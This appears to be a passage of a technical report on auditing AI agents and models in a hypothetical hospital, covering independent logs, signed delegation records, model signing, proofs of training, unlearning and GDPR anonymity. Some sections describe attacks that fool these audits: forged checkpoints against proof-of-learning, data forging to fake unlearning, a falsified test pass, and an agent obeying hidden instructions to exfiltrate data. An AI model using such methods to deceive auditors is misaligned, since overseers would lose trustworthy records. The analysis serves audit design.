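The outside log can contain false results if it records only messages to and from the model. In another experiment, the researchers' software changed a failed test result into a pass before it reached the model or the agent's log, so the outside log recorded the false pass too. The record of running programs revealed the change in all 11 cases where there was a failure to hide, because each program had also returned a code showing that it had failed.

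All of these experiments involved coding tasks of seven minutes or less. An agent that handles a hospital's mail for months would probably produce messier records and more false alarms.

### The second recorder sees private data too

A complete outside log would make the hospital's privacy problem worse by creating a second collection of medical records under someone else's control. To check everything the agent's software wrote, the recorder would need every chart and letter that the software sent to the model. Dai and colleagues found that their log needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and it took up 2.78 times as much in the format they used. Their second copy harmed nobody because they used synthetic data and public code.

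The outside log also needs protection from its own operator. The researchers compared their log with the copies the model's provider had kept, and all 708 calls matched exactly. The hospital could make this comparison only if an outside provider ran its model and kept the patients' data. Asking the provider to delete that data would be better for privacy but would remove the independent copy. If the hospital ran the model on its own computers, there would be no such copy.

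Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second recorder keep only the fields needed to check a particular claim, with limits on who can read them and for how long. To check whether the agent logged every external email, the mail gateway needs to record the time, recipient, message identifier and identity of the sending program, but not the text. The program's identity would show whether the agent or a member of staff sent an unexplained email.

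This smaller record can reveal a missing email, but not a false sentence in the agent's reasoning or a chart that the agent opened without permission. The chart system could record which charts the agent opened, and the server that issues permissions could record who approved what. These systems already handle the information, so having them keep the records exposes less than sending everything to a new organisation. The hospital should still make sure that the team responsible for the agent can't edit these systems' logs.

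The gateway could also keep a keyed hash of each message instead of a readable copy. An auditor with the key could then check whether the text in the agent's log was the text that went out. Dai and colleagues compared actual text, but hashes would not match if a program had changed the line breaks or added a footer, so the hospital would have to hash the message in a fixed format.

### Records that cross organisations

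Suppose the hospital's agent asks an agent at Dr Lind's practice to arrange a follow-up. That agent asks a laboratory's agent to book a blood test, and the laboratory books the wrong test. The hospital, the practice and the laboratory each have their own log. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found no standard that ensures such logs are consistent, refer to the same events in the same way, or even use compatible formats. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

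*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes a design that works without a shared log, so the three organisations don't have to agree on who would run one or what it would reveal about their patients. Each organisation's software signs a hash of every output it releases. When an agent passes a task to another organisation, both organisations sign a record of the handover. An investigator who receives these records can check which organisation released a message and whether each handover was authorised.

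The second signature protects against a stolen key. If only the laboratory signed the handover, a thief with its key could claim that Dr Lind's practice had requested another patient's results. The false record could point to a genuine earlier request and pass every check. With two signatures, the thief would also need the practice's key.

Keeping signed records adds little time. In Liu and Yu's test with a live language model, tasks took an average of 813 milliseconds with the records and 771 without them. In a separate test across three data centre zones, creating the records for a task took about 3.7 milliseconds and checking them took about 5. That test left out some of the overhead of a real system, such as encrypted connections and a secure key service.

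The records contain hashes instead of messages, which suits organisations that can't share medical data. But the design hashes each output without a salt, so someone could identify a short reply by hashing likely guesses and comparing the results. The random number in each record doesn't stop this, because it only prevents reuse and isn't part of the output's hash. The records also show which organisations worked together and when, and a handover to an HIV clinic might by itself reveal a diagnosis.

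An investigator still has to trust each organisation's software to sign what it released. She can check only the records she receives, and nothing in them would show that the laboratory had left an output unsigned. The design also requires someone to decide which organisations may register their keys.

### Proving permission without showing the chain

The practice may need to know that the hospital authorised a request, but not which clinician approved it or which agents passed it on. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that an authorised clinician gave the first permission, that no agent passed on more permission than it had received, and that the last permission covers this request. The practice would see the request and the proof, but not the names or the permissions in between.

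*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists this kind of proof as an open problem. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) presents a proof of concept for one part of the problem, tying the proof to a specific request. The paper notes that earlier work had used zero-knowledge proofs to check an agent's identity, code and compliance with policies, but it found none that treated permission for a single request as something to prove separately. The difference matters because an agent with a valid identity might still have no permission to open patient 448213's chart.

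A proof also needs exact rules for comparing permissions. If a clinician tells the agent to "arrange the usual follow-up", a computer can't easily decide whether that includes a blood test. Organisations also describe permissions differently, so the laboratory may not be able to tell whether the practice passed on broader permissions than it received. The hospital could avoid some of these problems by using a short list of standard tasks, each with fixed permissions, but the agent would be less flexible.

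The proof wouldn't show that the agent was acting as the clinician intended. Otsuka and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows hidden instructions to steal data from a database it may lawfully use; its proof of permission would still be valid.

Even when the permissions are hidden, the organisation that checks an agent's proofs can record when each one was made and for what kind of request. Otsuka and colleagues warn that, over thousands of requests, these records would reveal in detail how an organisation uses its agents. Investigators need to link such events to find out what happened, but privacy requires that nobody can link them, and the paper found no current framework that achieves both. The hospital could show the practice only the proof and keep the full chain of permissions for an investigator, but that chain would be another sensitive record for the hospital to protect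 and eventually erase.

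## Tracing a model to its data, and deleting data later

The hospital's log shows that model version discharge-7.3 wrote the email of 4 March 2029. If the summary was wrong, an investigator will want to know which notes, filters, settings and purchased model went into that version. The hospital needs the same information when a patient asks it to delete her data after training.

### From source data to deployed model

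A lineage record for discharge-7.3 might look like this:

| Stage | What the hospital records | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased model | Name, version, licence | Hash of the weights |
| Export | 1,180,000 notes from 2015 to 2026 | Merkle root |
| Filtering | 62,000 notes removed because patients refused, and 118,000 duplicates | Hash of the filtering code |
| Dataset notes-v4 | 1,000,000 notes | Merkle root 7be1… |
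| Fine-tuning | Three passes through the notes in batches of 100, so 30,000 steps | Hash of the code and settings |
| Checkpoints | A copy of the model after every 100 steps, so 300 copies | Hash of each copy |
| Release | Test results, approval, version number | Hash of the final weights |

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them. The hospital can link the entries in a hash chain, as it does in its other logs.

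A manifest is a signed list of a dataset's contents and history. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes one that commits to the data sources, the preprocessing, the licences and a quota for how much of each source a training pass may use. The hospital could use a quota to limit the share of notes from its HIV clinic.

The record can also cover individual training steps. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that records the documents in each batch, the test scores and a commitment to the updated weights. An auditor can check that the ledger is unbroken, starts from the expected model and ends at the released one. According to the paper, however, these checks don't show that the training ran correctly.

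To confirm that the hospital filtered out the 62,000 notes, an auditor needs the export that still contains them. The hospital may keep those notes in its medical files, but the patients refused to have them used for research, so an extra copy for AI audits would be hard to justify. It would be better for the auditor to watch the filter run once and sign the result. The hospital could then delete the export.

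### What a signature on a model proves

Signing a model lets its recipient detect whether someone has altered or replaced it. This matters because the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that uses it, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced OpenSSF's free software for signing models of any size or format, which hashes a model's files and signs the list of hashes.

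The signer can use an ordinary key pair or Sigstore, a free service that removes the need for long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how the recipient then checks that the signature matches the model and comes from the expected identity and login provider.

Sigstore's public service records signatures in a permanent public log, and the log can include the signer's email address. If a hospital employee signed with their own work account, the hospital couldn't later erase the address. Signing with a shared team account or the hospital's own keys would avoid this.

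Large model libraries have begun to adopt signing. NVIDIA signs every model version in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, on a prototype that signs models automatically when developers upload them. Signing at upload protects a model only from that moment on, so if an intruder had already altered the files, the signature would cover the altered files.

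*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* describes two dangers that call for different defences. An attacker may replace a model with malware, or a developer may train a model on poisoned or restricted data. A signature exposes the replacement but does little about the bad data, because a developer who doesn't know about the problem will sign the model anyway.

An AI bill of materials lists the components of an AI system, such as the base model, datasets, software libraries and licences, usually in one of two standard formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. In a draft internet standard, Sharif notes that these formats document a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic verification. Sharif also notes that Sigstore, which signs model files, doesn't cover where the training data came from. Otsuka and colleagues similarly criticise model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish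 with their models, because a card doesn't guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

Signing the bill of materials shows who vouched for it but doesn't prove that it is accurate. Suppose the hospital's data team accidentally trains on notes-v3, which still includes the 62,000 notes from patients who refused, and then signs a bill of materials that names notes-v4. Every signature would be valid even though the bill of materials names the wrong dataset.

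### Proof-of-learning

To find out whether notes-v4 really produced discharge-7.3, an auditor can repeat some of the training. In its simplest form, each step calculates

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · g(Wₜ, Bₜ)

where Wₜ is the current set of weights, Bₜ is the batch of notes, η is the step size and g is the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the model's average error on the batch. Anyone who has Wₜ, the batch and the settings can recompute Wₜ₊₁ and compare it with the record.

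*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a method for showing who trained a model. The developer saves regular checkpoints, the batch order, the settings and hashes of the data. For each pass through the data, the verifier finds the pairs of consecutive checkpoints between which the weights changed most, repeats the training steps between them, and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved weights. The results rarely match exactly because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

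This takes a lot of storage. If the hospital's model has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, 300 checkpoints take up 4.8 terabytes. It also exposes patients. Jia and colleagues give a formula for how much of the data the verifier will probably see. If the auditor replays a tenth of the steps in each of the three passes, the expected share is

1 − (1 − 0.1)³ = 27.1%

or 271,000 of the hospital's million notes.

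Jia and colleagues also require a separate proof for any model that a developer builds on. Otherwise, a thief could briefly fine-tune a stolen model and claim to have started from its weights by luck. The hospital's supplier might not provide such a proof, but the auditor could still accept the supplier's signed model as given and check only the fine-tuning.

Researchers soon found ways to cheat. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia et al., 2022) examined an earlier attack that invents checkpoints that differ so little that each false step falls within the verifier's tolerance. The attack worked only when checkpoints were recorded infrequently enough to require a generous tolerance, so the verifier could prevent it by demanding more frequent ones. Fang and colleagues then built attacks that needed less computation and worked under a wider range of settings.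 Because the verifier always checked the largest changes, an attacker could control which steps it would examine. They concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version of proof-of-learning without a better theory of how training behaves.

### Testing a declared dataset

Proof-of-learning was mainly meant to stop someone from claiming another developer's model. In our case, the hospital did train the model, but it may be lying to the auditor about the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces tests for this case.

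One test relies on the fact that a model temporarily fits recent training examples especially well. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the researchers calculate

M(d, W) = average error on unused examples − error on d

M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d and then slowly decline. If the hospital claims it used some notes between the fourth and fifth checkpoints but M doesn't rise for them at the fifth, the hospital probably didn't use them then. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, checking 1 per cent of the data was enough to reveal invented checkpoints and skipped data.

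As another safeguard, the developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash to generate the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one note would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't train first and then look for a more respectable dataset that fits the same record. The hospital could use this method to order its notes, but not to generate its starting weights, because those come from the supplier.

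The tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training, not counting any replay. They can't detect undeclared data through memorisation, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. Replaying a few randomly chosen segments of the run can help. It would probably reveal that the hospital had secretly left in all 62,000 notes from patients who refused, if they were spread evenly across the run, but it would probably miss a single extra note. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or small insertions meant to give a model a hidden behaviour. Because the verifier must also see the data, the weights and the code, they suggest doing the checks on an isolated computer that both sides trust.

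### Checking while the model trains

The software in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records every training step in a signed hash chain. Each entry contains a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the model before and after the step. The software also replays a random 1 per cent of the steps during the run itself, so outsiders can later check the record without repeating the training.

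The fingerprint has to be quick to compute but hard to forge. The software combines the weights in a fixed set of random ways and hashes the results. Changing only a few weights would almost certainly alter the fingerprint. To leave it intact, a change would have to spread across many weights, which makes it easier for the replay to detect. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a trained model without changing its fingerprint, and the software detected every meaningful attempt.

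The system was tested on models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. At the largest size, it made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. This is a big improvement on methods that store every checkpoint, but many commercial models are far larger than the largest one tested.

The 1 per cent sample works well against large-scale cheating. If the hospital falsified 500 steps, the chance of the replay missing all of them would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. But one patient's note appears in only three steps, one in each pass. If the hospital falsified only those three, the replay would have a 97 per cent chance of missing them all.

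The certificate can reveal whether a text was in the training data. This would help a publisher check whether its work was used, but someone with a leaked medical note could also use the certificate to learn that the patient was in the dataset. Liu and Sharma's system can guard against a false claim that the hospital left a note out, but only if the verifier has both the training data and the model.

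The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate this program. This assumption may be reasonable for academic leaderboards, which they built the system for, but it would be a weak basis for a dispute with a large company. Cryptographic proofs of training can remove the need for this assumption, but *OVIG* (2026) describes them as costly and difficult to use for routine training of large models.

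Replay may also be useful in arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes rerunning a random sample of a state's declared AI workloads to check that the state has described them truthfully. States would probably be even less willing than companies to hand over the data needed for this.

### Testing where a model came from

An investigator may be able to tell whether one model descends from another even without a lineage record. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that requires only the ability to send prompts to both models. The test uses random prompts with no obvious continuation and counts how often the two models produce the same next token (a word or part of a word). It reports a match if the suspected parent agrees with the suspected child significantly more often than any of a set of unrelated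 models does.

The researchers tested this on more than 600 public models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. Of the matches the test reported, 90 to 95 per cent were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true descendants. If a security flaw turned up in a well-known model, the hospital could use the test to check whether its supplier had built on that model.

The results depend on nobody trying to hide a model's origin. Heavy retraining or deliberate changes to the outputs could disguise it, and models trained on similar data may produce matching outputs by chance. Many models also have more than one ancestor. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this by mixing a model's parent and grandparent with unrelated candidates. The researchers took these relationships from what developers had declared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models,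 so the test relied on developers labelling their models honestly.

These tests trace a model to other models. They can't show that the hospital fine-tuned its model on a particular patient's note.

### Why membership inference is weak evidence

Membership inference is an attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The test usually measures how well the model predicts the text. An unusually low error suggests that the model was trained on it.

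To use a membership inference test as evidence, an accuser must show that the test would rarely give the same result for a model that had not trained on the disputed text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can show this for a large commercial model. It would require retraining the model without the text, probably many times, and outsiders have neither the full dataset nor the money.

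The usual shortcuts for checking whether a model was trained on a text are unreliable. Researchers often compare the suspected text with texts written after the model's training ended, but newer texts differ in other ways. For example, they may mention 2023, so the test may only detect which texts are new. Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts may be fairer, but other websites may have quoted or discussed the published version. The model could have learned from those pages without training on the article itself.

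*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) also found that the tests often flag examples that merely resemble the training data. Many discharge notes follow the same template, so a test might flag one patient's note because the model was trained on another's.

A publisher who prepares in advance can get much stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random nine-digit code to each article. If a model later finds the true code more predictable than nearly all the alternatives, chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For a code that ranks among the top 1,000 of the billion possibilities, the probability of a false accusation is at most

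1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = one in a million

The publisher must choose the code at random and independently of the training. Getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word is also strong evidence that it was trained on that passage. Neither method helps most patients, because they don't write their own notes and the model may never repeat those notes. Training with differential privacy would weaken such evidence further, because it limits how much any one note can affect the model.

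### Replay needs the data that erasure destroys

Jia and colleagues say that a developer should keep a copy of its training dataset if the training may be verified later. But the hospital may have to delete some of that data.

Suppose the hospital deletes a single note. The note appeared once in each of the three passes, so three batches are now incomplete. An auditor who has checkpoints only after every 100 steps can't repeat any of the three segments that contain those batches, a total of 300 steps, or 1 per cent of the training run.

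Each segment uses 10,000 notes, or one hundredth of the collection. If patients ask the hospital to delete 100 notes at random, the chance that a given segment can still be replayed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. After 1,000 deletions, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. Deleting a thousandth of the notes would therefore almost certainly make the entire run impossible to replay.

Saving the model after every step would preserve about 90 per cent of the steps after 1,000 deletions, but the checkpoints would take up 480 terabytes. The auditor could instead repeat a batch with 99 notes and allow for a larger error, but this would make it easier for the hospital to cheat.

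It is usually best to check the training before anyone asks for deletion. An auditor could replay a sample within weeks, sign the result and return the data. Liu and Sharma's software does the replay even earlier, during training. Choi and colleagues' check on the order of the data still works after deletion, because it needs only the hashes. The hospital would still have to salt those hashes and eventually destroy the salts, as it does for erased log entries. Once the data is deleted, a later auditor would have to rely on the earlier check and couldn't apply a better test to the same data.

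### What removal from a model means

Deleting a note from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Researchers call removing a note's influence from a model "unlearning".

Exact unlearning means training again without the note. Because training involves chance, two honest runs can give different weights, so the formal definition compares probabilities. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) expresses it as

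L(Θᵤ) = L(Θᵣ)

where Θᵤ is the model after unlearning, Θᵣ is a model trained without the note, and L is the distribution of possible results. The paper says that such definitions are generally impossible to audit, because nobody has the retrained model to compare against. It proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead.

For the hospital, exact unlearning means going back to the purchased model and repeating the fine-tuning without the deleted records. If someone asked the supplier to remove a web page, it would have to repeat the original training, which is much harder. One way to reduce the retraining is to divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. With ten parts, the hospital would retrain only one model after a deletion, but it would have to run all ten to write each summary.

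Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights. One method records how each batch changed the model and later subtracts the changes from batches that contained the deleted note. This takes much less computation than retraining, but some of the note's influence remains, because every later step started from weights that the note had affected.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that an auditor can't verify removal from the weights alone, because different data can produce the same model. Suppose the hospital trained on a batch that included a patient's note. It could search its other notes for a batch that changes the weights in almost the same way, and put that batch in the training record instead. The record would no longer mention her note, and each step would still pass a replay within the auditor's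 tolerance. The hospital could then leave the model unchanged and claim to have removed the note.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) points out that a developer could use the same trick to deny that it had ever used someone's data.

Data forging may be less of a threat in practice than this suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the known attacks could imitate a real training step. The errors were often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary hardware noise, so an auditor with a strict tolerance would detect them. The paper also suggests, but doesn't prove, that finding an exact match is computationally infeasible even for simple models. These results weaken the case against careful replay. They don't make it possible to prove removal from the weights alone, since an auditor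 who sees only the weights has no training steps to check.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can verify only the unlearning procedure. A useful proof therefore shows that the hospital ran an approved procedure on a committed dataset that excludes the patient's note, and that this procedure produced the new model. *zkUnlearner* (2025) does this with zero-knowledge proofs and adds defences against two known ways of choosing substitute data. Such a proof doesn't show that the hospital deleted the note from its backups or stopped using the old model.

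### When a model counts as anonymous

Whether the hospital has to change its model depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on this question in December 2024, at the request of Ireland's data protection authority. It concluded that a model is not automatically anonymous just because it consists of numbers rather than readable records.

Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant. One is that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model. The other is that a user could obtain such data through prompts, even by accident. An assessment of these risks must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. Regulators decide case by case and can ask for evidence, such as how the developer selected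 its training data and how well the model resisted attempts to extract personal data.

Membership inference can help test whether a model is anonymous, even though it can't prove that a developer used a particular text. If the attacks often succeed, the model may not be anonymous. If they fail, the hospital has some evidence that it is, but a better attack might succeed later.

The opinion also gives buyers a reason to ask for lineage records. If a supplier trained its model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, a company that uses it should have appropriately checked how the supplier developed it. Regulators can order a developer to delete part of a dataset or, if that isn't enough, the whole dataset or the model. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use unless the company using it processes personal data with it, as the hospital does whenever its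 agent reads a chart.

In 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published guidance that recommends testing whether a model reveals personal data. If a model isn't anonymous, people may have rights over it as well as over the dataset. Retraining is one way to respect those rights, but where it would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts other measures, such as filters that stop the model from producing their data.

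Courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data under copyright law. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, because it didn't store the pictures used to train it. The Munich court's reasoning supports the EDPB's view that a model can contain information that nobody can read directly from its weights, though neither ruling decides when a model contains personal data.

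### One patient's request

In May 2029, patient 448213 asks the hospital to remove her note from its training data. Suppose the law entitles her to this and she has only one note in the collection.

The hospital uses its index to find the note, gives the patient a copy of the note and its salt, then deletes both from the dataset and the backups. The remaining 999,999 notes keep their old salts and become notes-v5. An auditor can compare the lists of commitments for the two versions and see that exactly one entry is gone. The patient can use her copy to show that the missing entry was hers. The auditor doesn't have to read anyone else's note.

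The model is harder to deal with. The hospital could give discharge-7.3 the opening words of the note and see whether it produces the rest. If it does, the model clearly isn't anonymous with respect to her. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the hospital may leave the model alone, because another prompt might succeed. Because the notes contain diagnoses, retraining is the safer choice.

Retraining after every request could be expensive. If the GDPR's rule against undue delay permits it, the hospital might instead collect requests and retrain every few months, with a filter in place until then. When it retrains, an auditor can replay a sample of the training steps on notes-v5 and confirm that the new model started from the purchased one. If the hospital had only continued training discharge-7.3, the influence of her note could remain.

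The hospital can delete discharge-7.3's 300 checkpoints once the auditor has finished with them, but it may need discharge-7.3 itself to find out why the agent sent a wrong summary in March. If a legal claim is likely, the GDPR's exception for such claims may let the hospital keep one copy of the model under restricted access. Once the copy is no longer needed for the claim, the hospital should delete it and keep only its hash. The log will still show which version wrote the email, but nobody will be able to run that version again.

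Even complete retraining might not remove everything about her. Doctors often copy text from one note to another, and her sister's file may list her illness under family history. If so, the new model will have trained on that too, and comparing the two lists won't reveal it.

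## Zero-knowledge proofs about training

An auditor who checks the hospital's training by repeating part of it has to see patients' notes, and can't repeat any step whose notes the hospital has since deleted. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid both problems. The hospital would do the extra computing and hand over a short file that lets the auditor verify a statement about the training, but reveals nothing else about the notes or the model. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a proof that someone trained a model correctly on a committed dataset.

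An auditor needs only the file and the commitments to check the proof, so the check still works after the data is deleted. If the hospital had made such a proof for discharge-7.3, it could delete patient 448213's note in 2029 and an auditor could still verify the original training in 2035.

### Turning training into arithmetic

The hospital first commits to its notes, the purchased model's weights and the training settings. A Merkle root is enough for the notes. For the weights, many systems use a polynomial commitment, which treats a list of numbers as points on a curve. The hospital can later prove the height of the curve at any position the auditor picks, without showing her the list.

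It then writes each training step as equations, called constraints. Computing the gradient, which determines how a step changes the weights, takes a huge number of additions and multiplications. Some calculate the model's predictions for the batch, and others work backwards from the errors to find how each weight contributed. Every multiplication gives a constraint of the form c = a × b. The hospital must prove that it knows hidden values that satisfy all the constraints and match its commitments.

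Proof systems use whole numbers, so Verifiable Fine-Tuning, a system by Akgül and colleagues, converts a model's fractions by multiplying each number by a fixed scale and rounding the result. With a scale of 2¹⁴, or 16,384, the number 0.1 becomes 1,638. Rounding causes small errors, so the proof allows any update within a stated tolerance. The proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one a graphics processor normally does.

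### Sumcheck, lookup tables and folding

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks that most proofs about neural networks share: commitments, the sumcheck protocol and lookup tables.

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, and every entry in the result is a sum of products. Sumcheck lets the auditor check such a sum without adding it up herself. Suppose the hidden numbers are 2 and 5 in one matrix and 3 and 1 in the other, and the hospital claims that 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. Each pair of numbers defines a straight line:

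a(x) = 2 + 3x

b(x) = 3 − 2x

At x = 0 the lines give 2 and 3, and at x = 1 they give 5 and 1. The hospital sends the product of the two lines:

p(x) = 6 + 5x − 6x²

The auditor checks that p(0) + p(1) = 6 + 5 = 11. She then picks a random x, such as 10, and works out that p(10) = −544. The hospital opens its commitments at that position and shows that a(10) = 32 and b(10) = −17. Since 32 × −17 is also −544, the auditor accepts the claim.

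If the hospital had claimed 12, it would have had to send a different polynomial, because the true one adds up to 11. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two values of x. Real systems do all of this arithmetic modulo a large prime, and the auditor typically chooses x from about 2²⁵⁵ values, so there is practically no chance of choosing one where the polynomials agree. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds.

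In this simple version, the auditor learns that the two hidden products are 6 and 5, because those are p(0) and p(1). A zero-knowledge version prevents this by masking the polynomials with random numbers. Some systems omit the masking. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a prototype that proves how a language model produced an answer, but does not claim that the proof is zero-knowledge, because without masking it may reveal information about the weights. The hospital should therefore not assume that a short proof also keeps its notes private.

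Functions such as exponentials are awkward to build from additions and multiplications, so the two sides agree on a table of permitted input-output pairs. The hospital then proves that every pair it used is in the table.

The hospital now has a separate proof for each training step, with a fingerprint of the model before and after. Folding combines two neighbouring proofs into one, which also shows that the second step started from the model the first produced. Fifteen rounds of folding reduce the 30,000 proofs to one.

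### Proving every step

Akgül and colleagues apply this method to low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA. The trainer freezes the purchased model and trains two thin matrices beside each large one:

y = (W + BA)x

Here W is the frozen matrix, and B and A are the new ones. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536 weights, so the hospital has far fewer updates to prove.

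The auditor receives the dataset commitment and hashes of the starting model, the training settings and the final model. A valid proof shows that training the starting model on some sequence of batches from the committed dataset, under those settings, produces the final model. The proof should fail if the hospital skipped a step, changed the learning rate or used a note from outside the committed dataset. When Akgül and colleagues deliberately changed settings in experiments, the proofs failed immediately.

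The hospital can choose the batches publicly or privately. With public sampling, it publishes a random seed, from which the auditor can work out which entries went into each batch, and it must also show their places in the Merkle tree. The formula for the tree's leaves includes no salt, so the auditor could test guesses about notes that follow a template. Private sampling hides the choice and adds 6.4 per cent to the proving time. The researchers trained a model to predict from the proofs whether an example was in a batch, and it did no better than chance.

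Verifiable Fine-Tuning can also prove that the hospital kept to the quotas in its manifest, such as a limit on notes from its HIV clinic. In one simulated case, medical examples could make up at most 5 per cent of each pass. But the proof counts examples by labels that the trainer supplies. If staff had labelled the clinic's notes "general medicine", the proof could be valid even if the hospital had exceeded the limit.

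Proving slightly reduced the models' quality. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, was 2 to 3 per cent higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Proving a fact about hidden data

ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in 2024, lets an auditor learn a specific fact about a model or its training data without seeing either. The developer publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights, with a proof that training on that dataset produced those weights. The auditor can then request any agreed calculation on the data or model, and the developer runs it and returns the result with a proof that it is correct. The researchers built ZkAudit for image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which are much smaller than today's language models.

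This approach could prove to the patient who refused research use that her note is absent, which an ordinary Merkle tree can't do efficiently. If the hospital sorts the notes by patient number before committing to them, it can prove that her number falls between two neighbouring entries without revealing either one. It also has to prove once that the whole list is sorted.

Without the proof of training, the hospital could commit to a clean dataset, prove that it contains no refused notes, and then train on a different one. Even with the proof, the result depends on what the auditor searches for. A search for the patient's number would miss a copy of her note filed under her sister's number.

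*ZK-SR117* (2026) adapts the idea to banks. A supervisor and a bank agree on limits for fair-lending measures, and the bank commits to its validation data. The supervisor then supplies a random number that determines which rows the bank must use, so the bank can't pick the most favorable ones.

The same approach works for facts about a model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a developer prove how well a model scores on an auditor's test text. The auditor chooses a measure, the developer commits to the finished model, and only then does the auditor reveal the text. Because the developer can't change the model after seeing the text, they can't train it for the test. The paper calls the system a proof of training, but the proof doesn't cover the training steps or the data.

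The proof takes the same time however long the training lasted. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, using texts of 512 tokens. Checking took less than half a second. An auditor could use this to compare a model's errors on two groups of patients, or to measure how well it predicts a particular note. The second use would provide only the weak evidence of a membership inference test, though it would guarantee that the hospital hadn't altered the result. It would also expose the note to everyone who checks the proof, because the test text is part of the public statement.

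### Linking a model to an approved dataset

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof to link a model and its answers to a signed dataset, without proving the training steps. An authority first signs a description of the dataset, and the developer commits to the model's weights.

Namazi and colleagues designed their system with hospitals in mind. In their example, a clinician asks about the life expectancy of a hospital's breast cancer patients, and the answer should come from a model trained on that hospital's approved records. The system compares the subject of the question with descriptions of the available datasets and returns no result if none is close enough.

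A ZKPROV proof takes less than a second to make, but it is weaker than a proof of every training step. Namazi and colleagues describe it as a statistical guarantee that the model couldn't have reached its state without exposure to the approved data. This doesn't rule out exposure to other data, so the hospital could have trained on notes-v4 and then on the 62,000 notes from patients who refused. Thudi and colleagues' work on data forging shows that different datasets can lead to the same weights, which makes it hard to link a model to a dataset without evidence of the training steps that connect them.

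| System | What a valid proof shows | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Every update used committed data and the declared settings, within a tolerance | Whether the labels are true, and how the supplier trained the purchased model |
| ZkAudit | Training on the committed data produced the model, and the answer to a question about them is correct | Anything the auditor didn't ask, including whether the developer had a right to the data |
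| ZKPROV | A statistical link between the model and a dataset that an authority signed | Whether each training step was correct, and whether other data went in too |

The hospital would need Verifiable Fine-Tuning or something like ZkAudit for a dispute about refused notes. ZKPROV might be enough for a clinician who only wants to know that a model comes from an approved source.

### What a proof costs

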